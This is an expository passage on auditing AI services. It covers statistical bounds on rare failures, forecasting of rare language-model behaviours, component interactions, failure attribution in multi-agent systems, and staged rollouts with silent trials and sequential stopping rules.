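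The most direct solution is to make random exceptions to the service's rejections. The employer hires 80 of the 800 rejected applicants, chosen by lottery, and 12 of them do well. This success rate of 15% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and it implies that roughly 120 of the 800 were suitable. The service's accuracy is then about 84%.

| What the auditor knows or assumes about the 800 | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
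|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 96% |
| They are no more likely to be suitable than those hired | 32% | 96% |
| A lenient recruiter hired 500 of 1,000 similar applicants | 27% | 77% |
| The employer hired 80 of them by lottery, and 12 did well | 78% | 90% |

The lottery also shows how many suitable people the service missed, which can't be seen from the overall accuracy. About 120 of the people it rejected were suitable, so it found only 160 of about 280 suitable people, or 57%.

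Of these 80 hires, 68 do not do well, which is expensive for the employer and in some jobs could endanger others. The employer can reduce the expense and the danger by giving applicants just below the cut-off a higher chance of being hired than those far below it. The estimate remains valid as long as every rejected applicant has a known chance above zero and the auditor weights the results accordingly, counting someone with a one-in-twenty chance as 20 people. Interviewing the 80 instead of hiring them would cost even less, but would give the auditor only the interviewers' opinions.

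### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A service may work so well that a test of ordinary size finds no failures at all. The calculation is then the same as for the 59 clean items in a financial audit. If there are no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about

3 ÷ *n*

To support a claim that a system fails at most once in 10,000 trials, an auditor needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

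As with the audit sample, a service will pass reliably only if its true failure rate is much lower than the claimed rate. To have a 90% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure, it must have a true failure rate of about one in 285,000.

The conditions for the audit sample apply here too. Running 300 questions 100 times each produces 30,000 outputs, but the auditor learns little about any other questions. If the grader misses half of all failures, an auditor who sees no failures in *n* outputs can set the upper limit on the failure rate no lower than 6 ÷ *n*, which is one in 5,000 for 30,000 outputs.

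#### The limits set out in 1993

Two papers from 1993 showed how quickly such testing becomes impossible, using examples from aircraft and other systems in which a software error can kill people. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. With one copy, testers would wait more than a million years to see a failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

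Finding and fixing bugs during testing does not save enough time. Butler and Finelli took data on one program whose failure rate had fallen with each fix and assumed the rate would keep falling at the same pace. Testers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli's figures depend on how often the system receives an input. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second has to be almost perfect on each one. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Many AI services make decisions at this slower pace, and their users tolerate more than one error in a billion. But Butler and Finelli also point out that testers must determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than running the program.

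Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the problem in terms of what an observer may believe. If the observer starts with no relevant knowledge and the system runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it survives another *s* hours is

*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, and a 9% chance of running for another 10,000.

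They found that other evidence could fill only part of the gap. A developer's good record provides limited assurance. If *n* out of *n* earlier products met the standard, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next one to meet it with probability (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, which is much too low if a failure would be catastrophic. Having several separately written versions vote also helps less than it seems to, because different versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A good record combined with a long test without failures justifies more confidence than either does alone, but not dramatically more.

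People later cited the 1993 paper for fixed numerical limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In the retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject that reading because the limit depends on the system and the evidence about it. Cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests possible, so doubts about whether the test oracle can be trusted have become more important.

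#### Starting from earlier evidence

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how far earlier evidence can reduce the road testing needed for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the 3 ÷ *n* rule, showing with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe requires 275 million miles without a fatality.

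Suppose engineers are already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues calculate the result for the least favourable beliefs consistent with that 90%, so that no hidden assumption makes the car look safer. They find that 69 million miles are enough, because the test only has to roughly double the odds that the car is safe, from 9:1 to 19:1. With a prior confidence of 10%, the odds have to rise from 1:9 to 19:1, and the car needs 476 million miles.

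The same approach applies to updates. If the engineers are 99% sure that a new version is no worse than one that has driven 69 million clean miles, the new version needs about 19 million more. If they are only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the first version did.

So the disagreement with Littlewood and Strigini is about where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. That is reasonable for a car, but it's hard to think of an equivalent for a service that gives legal advice, where no simple program can tell whether an answer is dangerously wrong.

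Error estimates also depend on how well failures are recorded. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that decides when a self-driving car should brake. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by braking for no reason. If the log records only that it failed, not how, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. Some of the monitor's successes are also uncertain, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary, just as an employer who rejects an applicant doesn't find out how that person would have performed. Assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually by simulation.

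#### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone inputs

A language model's responses to the same query vary, so a tester can measure a failure probability for each query, even if no failure has appeared in ordinary testing. A plain count of failures leaves out this information. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to predict how likely the worst query in a much larger deployment is to cause a failure.

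The tester takes the ten test queries with the highest failure probabilities and converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). In many datasets, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises through the highest values. The tester fits a line to the ten queries and extends it to estimate failure probabilities for rarer queries. With 1,000 test queries, the tester can estimate the failure probability of the worst query in 100,000.

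Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test queries and not just the worst ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

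A tenfold error might decide whether a system passes an audit, because a forecast failure rate of one in 10,000 could mean a true rate of one in 1,000. The forecasts also assume that the queries in use resemble the test queries, but people who want harmful answers will adapt theirs. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to work for billions of queries but have not checked it at that scale.

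Measuring the probabilities can itself require thousands of responses per query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful responses more often, and then correct for the alteration. Suppose 50 of 500 responses from the altered model are harmful, and each of them is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original model. The estimate for the original model is

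(50 × 0.001) ÷ 500 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. On their benchmarks, such estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

Their results also show that checking only one response per query can miss many failures. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely response to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. After 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests had received at least one harmful answer.

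The 500 responses measure the risk for one query, not for the whole range of uses, so they do not replace the 30,000 clean trials. Even a harmless rewording of the query could change that risk by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues therefore combine the estimates for many queries to forecast the average and worst risk for unseen ones, which again requires representative test queries. They also rely on an automatic grader to classify responses as harmful. This form of importance sampling requires access to the model's internal activity and the probabilities of its responses, so an auditor who can only send queries to a service cannot use it.

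## Evaluating components that affect one another

An auditor who knows the error rate of every component still cannot calculate the error rate of the whole service. Suppose a service answers customers' questions in four stages, each of which handles 95% of its cases correctly. If the stages fail independently and none repairs an earlier mistake, the service answers 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the questions correctly. But a later stage may catch a mistake or make it worse, and the 95% may come from a test in which the other stages were different. Engineers call this entanglement, meaning that changing one component alters how others behave.

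### Why a better component can make a service worse

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google on maintaining such systems, describes a problem called entanglement. A learned model mixes many inputs, so if one starts to take different values, or if developers add or remove one, the importance of all the others may change. The paper's rule, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", also applies to training settings and the selection of data.

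Chains of models have the same problem. Developers sometimes adapt an existing model to a slightly different task by training a second model to correct its outputs. The second model learns to offset the first one's usual mistakes, so a more accurate first model can make the final output worse. Stacking several such corrections may lead to what Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock, in which improving any single part makes the whole system less accurate.

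Inputs that belong to another company are riskier still, because the owner can change them at any time. Suppose the recruitment service uses a supplier's transcription tool that understates its confidence by 20 points. The service sends a recording to staff if the reported confidence is below 50, which corresponds to a true confidence below 70. If the supplier corrects the scores, a recording with a true confidence of 60 that used to show 40 and go to staff will show 60 and go straight to the model. Doubtful transcripts will then help decide who gets an interview, even though the tool's scores are more accurate.

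Sculley and colleagues based their rule on experience and did not measure how often changes interact. Later experiments have also found pairs of changes with no detectable interaction, so the rule makes more sense as a reason to test than as a law.

### A remark about stress that becomes a crisis report

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical chain of suppliers that turns a passing remark into a high-priority case with a formal report. An employee tells a company's mental health chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work. An outside AI service checks whether all this indicates a mental health crisis and returns a positive result, which triggers a crisis plan. The plan goes to the company's server and then to a language model, which writes a therapeutic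 reply to a crisis.

No component in this chain has to be faulty. The database returned relevant messages, the outside service may have sensibly classified the text it received, and the language model followed the plan. Neumann and Singh call the accumulation of such effects a cascade and describe three obstacles to auditing one.

- **Non-modularity:** the components do not stay separate. A cook can take one ingredient out of a salad but not out of a blended soup, and sometimes it is the combination that tastes wrong.
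- **Opacity:** each company usually sees only the part it manages. An open model does not solve this, because the databases, filters and programs around it may remain closed.
- **Dynamism:** the chain can change from one request to the next. A negative result from the outside service would have sent the message down another path, and an AI agent may choose its tools only while it is working.

An audit of the language model alone would miss this case, because it would not include the database or the crisis check. An audit of the finished chatbot might detect the unwanted report but not explain it. Neumann and Singh have no data on how often cascades cause harm, and they leave methods for auditing cascades to future research. For now, auditors can borrow most of what they need from software testing and experimental design.

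### From the system boundary to single replacements

An auditor starts by setting the system boundary, which determines what the audit will examine and what it will leave out. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a scoping review of AI system audits, found three places where such audits look for faults. In a hospital, an auditor could check whether formatting errors arise when patient records pass into a diagnostic model (inter-component integration). A wider boundary would include how physicians use the model's recommendations when deciding whom to treat first (system-environment integration). The widest would cover several AI systems, such as a commercial language model and a second system that uses its summaries to predict patients' risk (multi-system integration).

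The auditor lists each component within the boundary and records its owner, version, inputs and outputs, and whether the auditor can replace it. The list depends on how much of the system the auditor can see. To an outsider, a content moderation service looks like one component, but its developers know that it contains a model, several filters and a queue for human review. If an agent chooses tools as it works, the design documents may omit some of them, so the auditor also needs logs of real requests.

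The auditor next runs an end-to-end test of the complete service, from the user's question to the final answer. The result shows how well this combination of components works, which is usually what readers of the report want to know. A test of one part cannot replace it. The scoping review mentions an audit of melanoma classification systems that measured only the model's performance. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026) draws on twelve months of running services that each use several models. It reports that the usual speed and error figures for single models did not reveal problems in the service as a whole.

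To learn what each component contributes, the auditor replaces or removes it, leaves the rest unchanged and reruns the same cases. *QUIVER* (2026) describes a service in which a reranker sorted search results before a language model used them. A test of the reranker alone would have shown that it did its task. But its output varied from run to run about twice as much as that of the next most variable stage, with no evident benefit to the final answers. When the team removed it, the answers improved, became more consistent and arrived faster.

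### Two upgrades that fail together

Replacing one component at a time can still miss an interaction. Suppose the customer service has a search tool that finds company documents and a model that writes answers from them. Each component's supplier offers a new version, and the auditor measures the share of correct answers for all four combinations of old and new versions.

| | Old model | New model |
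|---|---|---|
| **Old search tool** | 80% | 85% |
| **New search tool** | 84% | 78% |

The new tool alone adds 4 points and the new model alone adds 5. If the gains simply added up, both together would reach 89%, but the service gets only 78%. The difference is the interaction. In the form that *Beneath the Surface* (2026) uses, it is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects:

(78 − 80) − [(84 − 80) + (85 − 80)] = −2 − 9 = −11 points

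One possible explanation is that the new tool returns twenty documents instead of three, with the best ones first. The old model uses only the first few, so it benefits from the better order. The new model uses all twenty, including outdated price lists.

Each supplier could truthfully report that its upgrade improved the old service, and neither supplier's test would reveal the problem. Testing the new model after the company had installed the new tool would reveal it, because the score would fall from 84% to 78%. The auditor therefore has to test each upgrade in the service that customers will use.

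Measuring an interaction takes more data than measuring one replacement, because all four percentages are uncertain. With 200 separately drawn questions for each combination, the 95% margin on the interaction is

1.96 × √[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.84 × 0.16 + 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.78 × 0.22) ÷ 200] ≈ 0.107

or 10.7 points, so the auditor could only just distinguish −11 from zero. With 1,000 questions each, the margin falls to 4.8 points. Asking all four versions the same questions usually narrows it further.

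Measured interactions between components vary. *Beneath the Surface* split revisions of AI agents into two components and tested each component alone and both together. For two revisions from the HyperAgents method, the interaction was −6.3 and −6.6 points. For two from another method, it was 0.0 and +2.1, both with margins of error that included zero. In six of eight cases, the complete revision was still more reliable than either component alone. A negative interaction often means only that the combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains.

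*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports a large shortfall of this kind in systems that search for documents and pass them to a language model. Four improvements, measured one at a time, had gains that added up to 0.255 on a search-quality score that started at 0.412. The best combined system gained 0.071, or 28% of that, partly because several components duplicated one another's work. The comparison is rough because the best system did not contain exactly those four improvements.

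The number of combinations grows quickly as components are added. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components for an agent that ran on a small language model. Over ten repetitions, the agent with only tool use scored 0.233 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the agent with all five components scored 0.177. Tool use alone scored higher in eight of the ten repetitions, so a single run could have given the opposite result.

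Ten components with two versions each have 1,024 possible combinations. To avoid testing them all, statisticians use factorial designs, which vary several components at once in a balanced pattern. A well-chosen set of 128 combinations is enough to estimate the effect of each component and the interaction of every pair, provided that interactions among three or more are negligible. *CAFE* (2026) applies factorial designs to AI services and repeats the runs to separate real differences from random variation and from differences in how hard the questions are.

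### Injected faults and logs

The tests described so far use working components, while fault injection shows what happens when one fails. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) deliberately degraded the evidence inside a multi-stage language model system and recorded whether later stages detected the problem and recovered. One of those stages was software called the audit stage, and the paper makes clear that it was no substitute for an independent audit.

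To test the customer service, the auditor could insert an outdated price list for 100 questions. Suppose a filter stops 70 of the wrong answers, staff stop 10 of the remaining 30, and 20 reach customers. The staff caught only a third of the wrong answers that reached them, although they had seemed a strong safeguard in the design. The auditor can also disconnect a supplier. According to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, the Argentine financial start-up Belo lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. A test could have shown in advance whether the service would stop safely.

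Finally, the auditor traces individual failures through the logs. A useful log records each component's input, output and version, so the auditor can trace a wrong answer back to the point where the error began. In the chatbot example, a log of only the final reply would show an inappropriate response to a crisis, while the full log would also show that the crisis first appeared after the database added the late-night messages.

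### Which component to blame

Even with a complete log, auditors may not be able to trace a failure to a single cause. In the chatbot case, the company could have prevented the report by leaving out the work messages, changing the crisis check, or having a person review the case before anyone filed the report. Any one of these changes would have been enough, and a different owner is responsible for each.

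The two upgrades raise the same difficulty. Whichever component the company installed second appears to have caused the fall to 78%, from 84% if it was the new model or from 85% if it was the tool. Averaging each component's effect over both orders attributes 1.5 points of the overall 2-point loss to the tool and 0.5 to the model. That may be a fair way to divide the loss, but it does not mean that either component lowers quality by itself.

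#### Repairs to a captioning system

Researchers met these problems well before today's AI agents. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) examines a system that captioned pictures. A detector listed words for the picture's contents, a language model turned the words into possible captions without access to the picture, and a reranker chose one. All three components contributed to an error in which a caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had given the word "blender" a low score, the language model had built an odd sentence around it, and the reranker had picked that sentence.

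Nushi and colleagues estimated how much repairs would help before anyone built them. They paid online workers to correct the output of one component, ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and had workers rate the new captions. Sometimes a correct repair made the caption worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed that word, the language model produced a caption about a person, because its training made a bear with glasses unlikely.

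| Repair | Satisfactory captions, 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector: objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector: activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector: objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All components | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities seemed to do slight harm, both alone and on top of the object repairs. Differences of about one point could be due to chance, so single cases such as the teddy bear are better evidence that a repair can backfire. The reranker result is much clearer. The designers had expected more from improving the detector, but a test of the whole system, which cost less than $2,000, showed they were wrong.

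#### Failure attribution in teams of AI agents

In a multi-agent system, AI agents with different roles divide up a task. One agent might search the web while another does the calculations. Researchers have tried to automate failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failure.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

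More detailed logs make it easier to trace a failure to the agent and step that caused it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures with the inputs, outputs and settings of every step. With the full record, their main method identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. With only the outputs, those figures were about 54% and 17%. Rerunning the system from a suspected step raised the accuracy for steps to 33.3%. In all these tests, the method had the correct answer to the task. Without it, the main method's accuracy fell to 59.1% for agents and 26.1% for steps, which is closer to what an auditor who lacks the correct answers could expect.

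Newer methods do better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then follows those links backwards and forwards from suspicious steps. In one example, an agent retrieved a ranking of films at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the system gave the wrong count at step 19. The method found the mistake at step 16 by following these links.

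| Study | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 natural failures | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 natural failures, full logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | The same, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | The 184 failures of 2025 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 failures from injected errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |

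The last row comes from the Who&When Pro collection. Its makers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, so they knew the cause (*ReCast*, 2026). But an inserted error can leave traces that natural errors do not. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in 310 of 311 runs from one system in the collection, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error. Anyone could find the error in those runs by picking the last step with written reasoning, without understanding the task.

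On another collection, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a simple classifier that saw only the words of the current step. Both were right in 50.3% of cases. The classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. An auditor choosing a tool to diagnose real failures should therefore give little weight to its score on inserted ones. Auditors should be equally cautious about results on faults they inject themselves, because a filter may detect these more easily than the faults that occur in use.

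Some of the remaining errors may be reasonable answers that differ from the benchmark's. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts separately marked every step they thought had caused a failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three agreed on only 16.2%, and only one expert marked 56.1%. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts that it starts by writing code. The paper concludes that earlier benchmarks underrated AI models by accepting only one answer.

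Which agent is responsible for a failure also depends on how responsibility is defined. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose task is to check facts, lets it through. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the first agent is responsible, while Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. This difference could matter in a contract between two suppliers.

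An audit report is easier to defend if it lists the repairs that would each have prevented a failure, and who owns each repair, than if it names one culprit. Counts over many failures are also more reliable than verdicts on single failures. In one widely used multi-agent system, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, even though they were often wrong about individual failures.

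### What aerospace audits require

Aircraft makers have long had to combine parts from many suppliers, and the industry has had audits of system integration since the 1960s. They are now mandatory for all aircraft. Auditors check, for example, whether components hand over to one another in the right order, whether adding a part reduces a safety margin, and whether the system alerts the right people to a fault. According to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, these audits meet three conditions:

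1. The auditors are independent and external.
2. They follow a systematic, traceable process under a standard or certification framework.
3. They test at the level of the requirement, so a requirement for the whole system needs a test of the whole system.

The review screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that treat integration as a central part of an AI audit. All 58 cover more than the model, since that was a condition for inclusion. Most describe audits without an independent external auditor, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Only three of the 33 qualities that the audits assess are specific to integration: compatibility (whether the connections between parts work), completeness (whether any necessary part is missing) and oversight (whether someone has clear authority over decisions). Each appears in about a tenth of the documents or fewer.

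The reviewers searched mostly academic databases, in November 2024, and excluded the standards of two major standards bodies. Company audits and recent practice may therefore be better than the review suggests. But published audits that outsiders can read and compare are still rare.

Aerospace already had rules for integration audits when two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The review attributes the crashes partly to control software that went into use without adequate review, and partly to pilots' lack of training in how to counter its errors. The value of the rules depends on whether someone applies them after each change and whether the audit covers the people who operate the system.

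### Suppliers inside and outside the scope

Auditors who write SOC 2 reports on service companies have two established ways to deal with a company's supplier. Under the inclusive method, the report covers the supplier's relevant controls along with the company's own. The auditor tests both, and the supplier has to cooperate and make its own written assertion. Under the carve-out method, the report describes what the supplier does but excludes its controls from the examination. It lists the controls the company assumes the supplier has and covers how the company monitors the supplier, for example by reading the supplier's own SOC 2 report.

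A carve-out report on the customer service could therefore be entirely favourable without covering the model that writes the answers. The inclusive method would cover the suppliers' controls, but not how their components interact. Even if the auditor confirmed that the search supplier and the model supplier both had sound testing procedures, the two new versions together could still answer only 78% of questions correctly, and only a test of the combination would show this.

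AI audits often leave out suppliers. Only about a quarter of the documents in the scoping review discuss a role for them, and model providers rarely work with the companies that build on their models to trace the whole supply chain. One of the reviewed audits covered AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca. Outside partners supplied some of the data and models, which limited what both the company and its auditors could examine.

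An auditor without access to a supplier's component can still learn a lot about it if its inputs and outputs are visible. Suppose experts find 50 wrong answers from the customer service system. In 30 cases the search tool had returned the right document, so the mistake arose later. For the other 20, the auditor supplies the right document by hand and runs the rest of the system again, as Nushi and colleagues did with captions. If 12 answers become correct, perfect search would have prevented 12 of the 50 failures. The auditor should do the same for a sample of correct answers, because some of them may become wrong.

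If the supplier sells the search tool and the model as one closed package, the auditor can treat the package as a single component and compare it with a rival's. That would show whether the package is a good choice, but not which part of it fails. The company can also ask the supplier to keep a fixed version available so that the test results stay valid. Sculley and colleagues recommend this remedy for unstable inputs, though it means running an older version for longer.

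## Learning how a service performs through staged use

Before release, an auditor can test a service only on existing or invented cases. Staged use adds the cases that arise in practice. The auditee introduces the service in steps and reviews the evidence before extending it further, so a fault that testing missed affects few people before someone notices it.

Medicine has long used this approach. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), a review of AI that helps doctors treat an irregular heartbeat, sets out six stages. Developers build the model on past data, test it on data from other places and periods, run it alongside normal care without using its output, let some clinicians use it, compare it with conventional treatment in a randomised trial, and keep monitoring it after release. For most other services, four stages are enough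 after the tests on past data.

| Stage | What the team measures | Who may be harmed | What the auditor checks | What should stop the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial: the service runs on real cases but nobody acts on its outputs | Errors on current cases, missing inputs, delays, number of alerts | Hardly anyone, apart from the use of their data | Nobody saw the outputs, the version stayed fixed and every case counted | Errors above the limit, or inputs that often arrive late or not at all |
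| Limited pilot: staff act on the outputs in some cases | Final decisions, how often staff overrule the service, complaints | The people in the pilot | How the team chose the cases, and whether it kept a comparison group | Errors above the limit, a serious injury or loss, or loss of the comparison group |
| Wider release: more sites and users | Results for each site, language and group | People unlike those in the pilot | Each site meets the criteria on its own | A breach at one site stops that site; breaches at several stop them all |
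| Full operation | Changes in inputs, outputs and outcomes; incidents | Everyone the service affects | Logs, updates, and what the team did after each alarm | An unresolved alarm, an untested update, or no working fallback |

### Running the service without acting on it

Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a silent trial of a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay in hospital. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) reports that the model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions over six months. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them and later compared them with the actual stays. If clinicians had seen a prediction of three days, they might have planned a discharge for the third day and made the prediction come true.

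A silent trial can overturn good results from development. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that detects a blockage in infants' kidneys. Its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images all differed from those in development. After they dealt with these problems, the model's AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

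Silent trials can also fill part of the gap in the recruitment example. Suppose recruiters pick 200 of 1,000 applicants for interviews while the service silently picks its own 200, and 120 people are on both lists. The auditor can then learn from the interviews how many suitable people the service would have rejected among the 80 whom only the recruiters picked. The auditor still doesn't know how many suitable people there were among the 80 whom only the service picked or the 720 whom neither picked.

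*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for conducting silent trials in health care. Without guidelines, anyone can call almost any dry run a silent trial. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write them, wants silent trials to become mandatory for medical AI, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. Until guidelines exist, an auditor needs to see a trial's protocol before giving any weight to a claim that the service passed.

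### What changes when people act on the outputs

A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to the service. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) therefore distinguishes silent trials from interventional studies, which test whether showing clinicians the output changes patients' outcomes, safety or the clinicians' behaviour. In a pilot of the recruitment service, the employer could randomly assign one application in ten to the service, so that managers cannot pick the easy ones, and leave the rest to recruiters.

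A wider release reaches people and places that the pilot left out, and an average can hide poor performance among them. If the service fails in 1.5% of 9,000 cases at its first site and in 6% of 1,000 cases at a new one, the overall failure rate is 1.95%. That meets a limit of 2%, even though the rate at the new site is three times the limit.

Once the service is in full operation, it changes the outcomes the auditor uses to judge it. Suppose a hospital's warning system raises 100 alerts, and 30 of these patients would have become seriously ill without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 early and prevent 20 of the 30 illnesses. The records show only ten correct alerts, so the system appears to be right 10% of the time instead of 30%. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls such treatments confounding medical interventions. One remedy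 is to handle a small random share of cases the old way, but few hospitals would withhold a warning that might save a life. This is a reason to collect as much evidence as possible during the silent trial.

### Stopping rules and repeated checks

The parties have to fix the limit and the version before the first case, as with any provisional threshold. The auditee should also write down what counts as a failure, who decides whether one occurred, and who has the authority to stop. The auditor can then check what the team did against that document.

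The rule also has to allow for repeated checks. Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 2%, and each month the team examines 100 new cases and raises an alarm if five or more have failed. A service that fails in exactly 2% of cases has a 5.1% chance of a false alarm in any one month. Over twelve months, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.949¹² ≈ 47%

A team that knows this may start to ignore alarms. Checking only once a year would avoid the problem, but a bad service would then run for a year.

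A sequential test allows the team to look after every case without inflating the risk of a false alarm. The team chooses a failure rate that it wants to detect, here 5%, and keeps a score that starts at 1. After each case it multiplies the score by how much more likely the result is at a 5% failure rate than at 2%:

- after a failure, by 0.05 ÷ 0.02 = 2.5
- after a success, by 0.95 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.969

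The team raises the alarm as soon as the score reaches 20. After 100 cases, the score depends on the number of failures:

| Failures in 100 cases | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 13 |
| 7 | 34 |

The team will have raised the alarm by the time the seventh failure occurs. Five failures spread over the 100 cases might not trigger it, although they would have under the monthly rule. If all five had occurred in the first 50 cases, the score would have reached about 24.

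The threshold of 20 keeps the risk of a false alarm at or below 5%, however long the test runs. If the true failure rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.969, which is about 1. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game and cannot go into debt. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, since a higher chance would make the game profitable on average.

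A team that can check the results at any time needs more cases than an auditor who fixes the sample size in advance. To rule out a 5% failure rate, the team can run the test in reverse and wait for the score to fall to one twentieth. This takes 97 cases if none of them fails, compared with 59 for the auditor. If the true rate is 5%, the alarm comes after about 200 cases on average. A service that fails in 3% of cases also exceeds the limit, but its score tends to drift slowly downwards because the team built the test to detect 5%. The team can reduce this weakness by keeping separate scores for failure rates of 3%, 4% and 5% and raising the alarm when their average reaches 20.

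A long good record can also delay an alarm. After 500 cases with ten failures, the score is about 0.002. If the failure rate then rises to 5%, the team may need more than 500 further cases to reach 20. Resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1 makes the test react faster, but a service that runs long enough will eventually cause a false alarm. A reset rule is therefore better suited to full operation, where an alarm leads to an investigation, than to a pilot in which one alarm ends the project.

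All this assumes that someone can promptly tell whether each case failed. When outcomes take longer to appear, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests monitoring an earlier outcome. For example, a team whose model predicts 30-day survival could check how well it predicts five-day survival and treat a decline as a warning. The early outcome needs its own limit, because a model can predict the first five days well and the rest badly.

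### An audit that does not end

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, a 2026 position paper by Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, extends this idea from a single failure rate to auditing as a whole. It treats a requirement such as fairness or safety as a constraint, and auditing as continuously estimating the risk that the service is violating it. When the risk passes an agreed level, someone intervenes.

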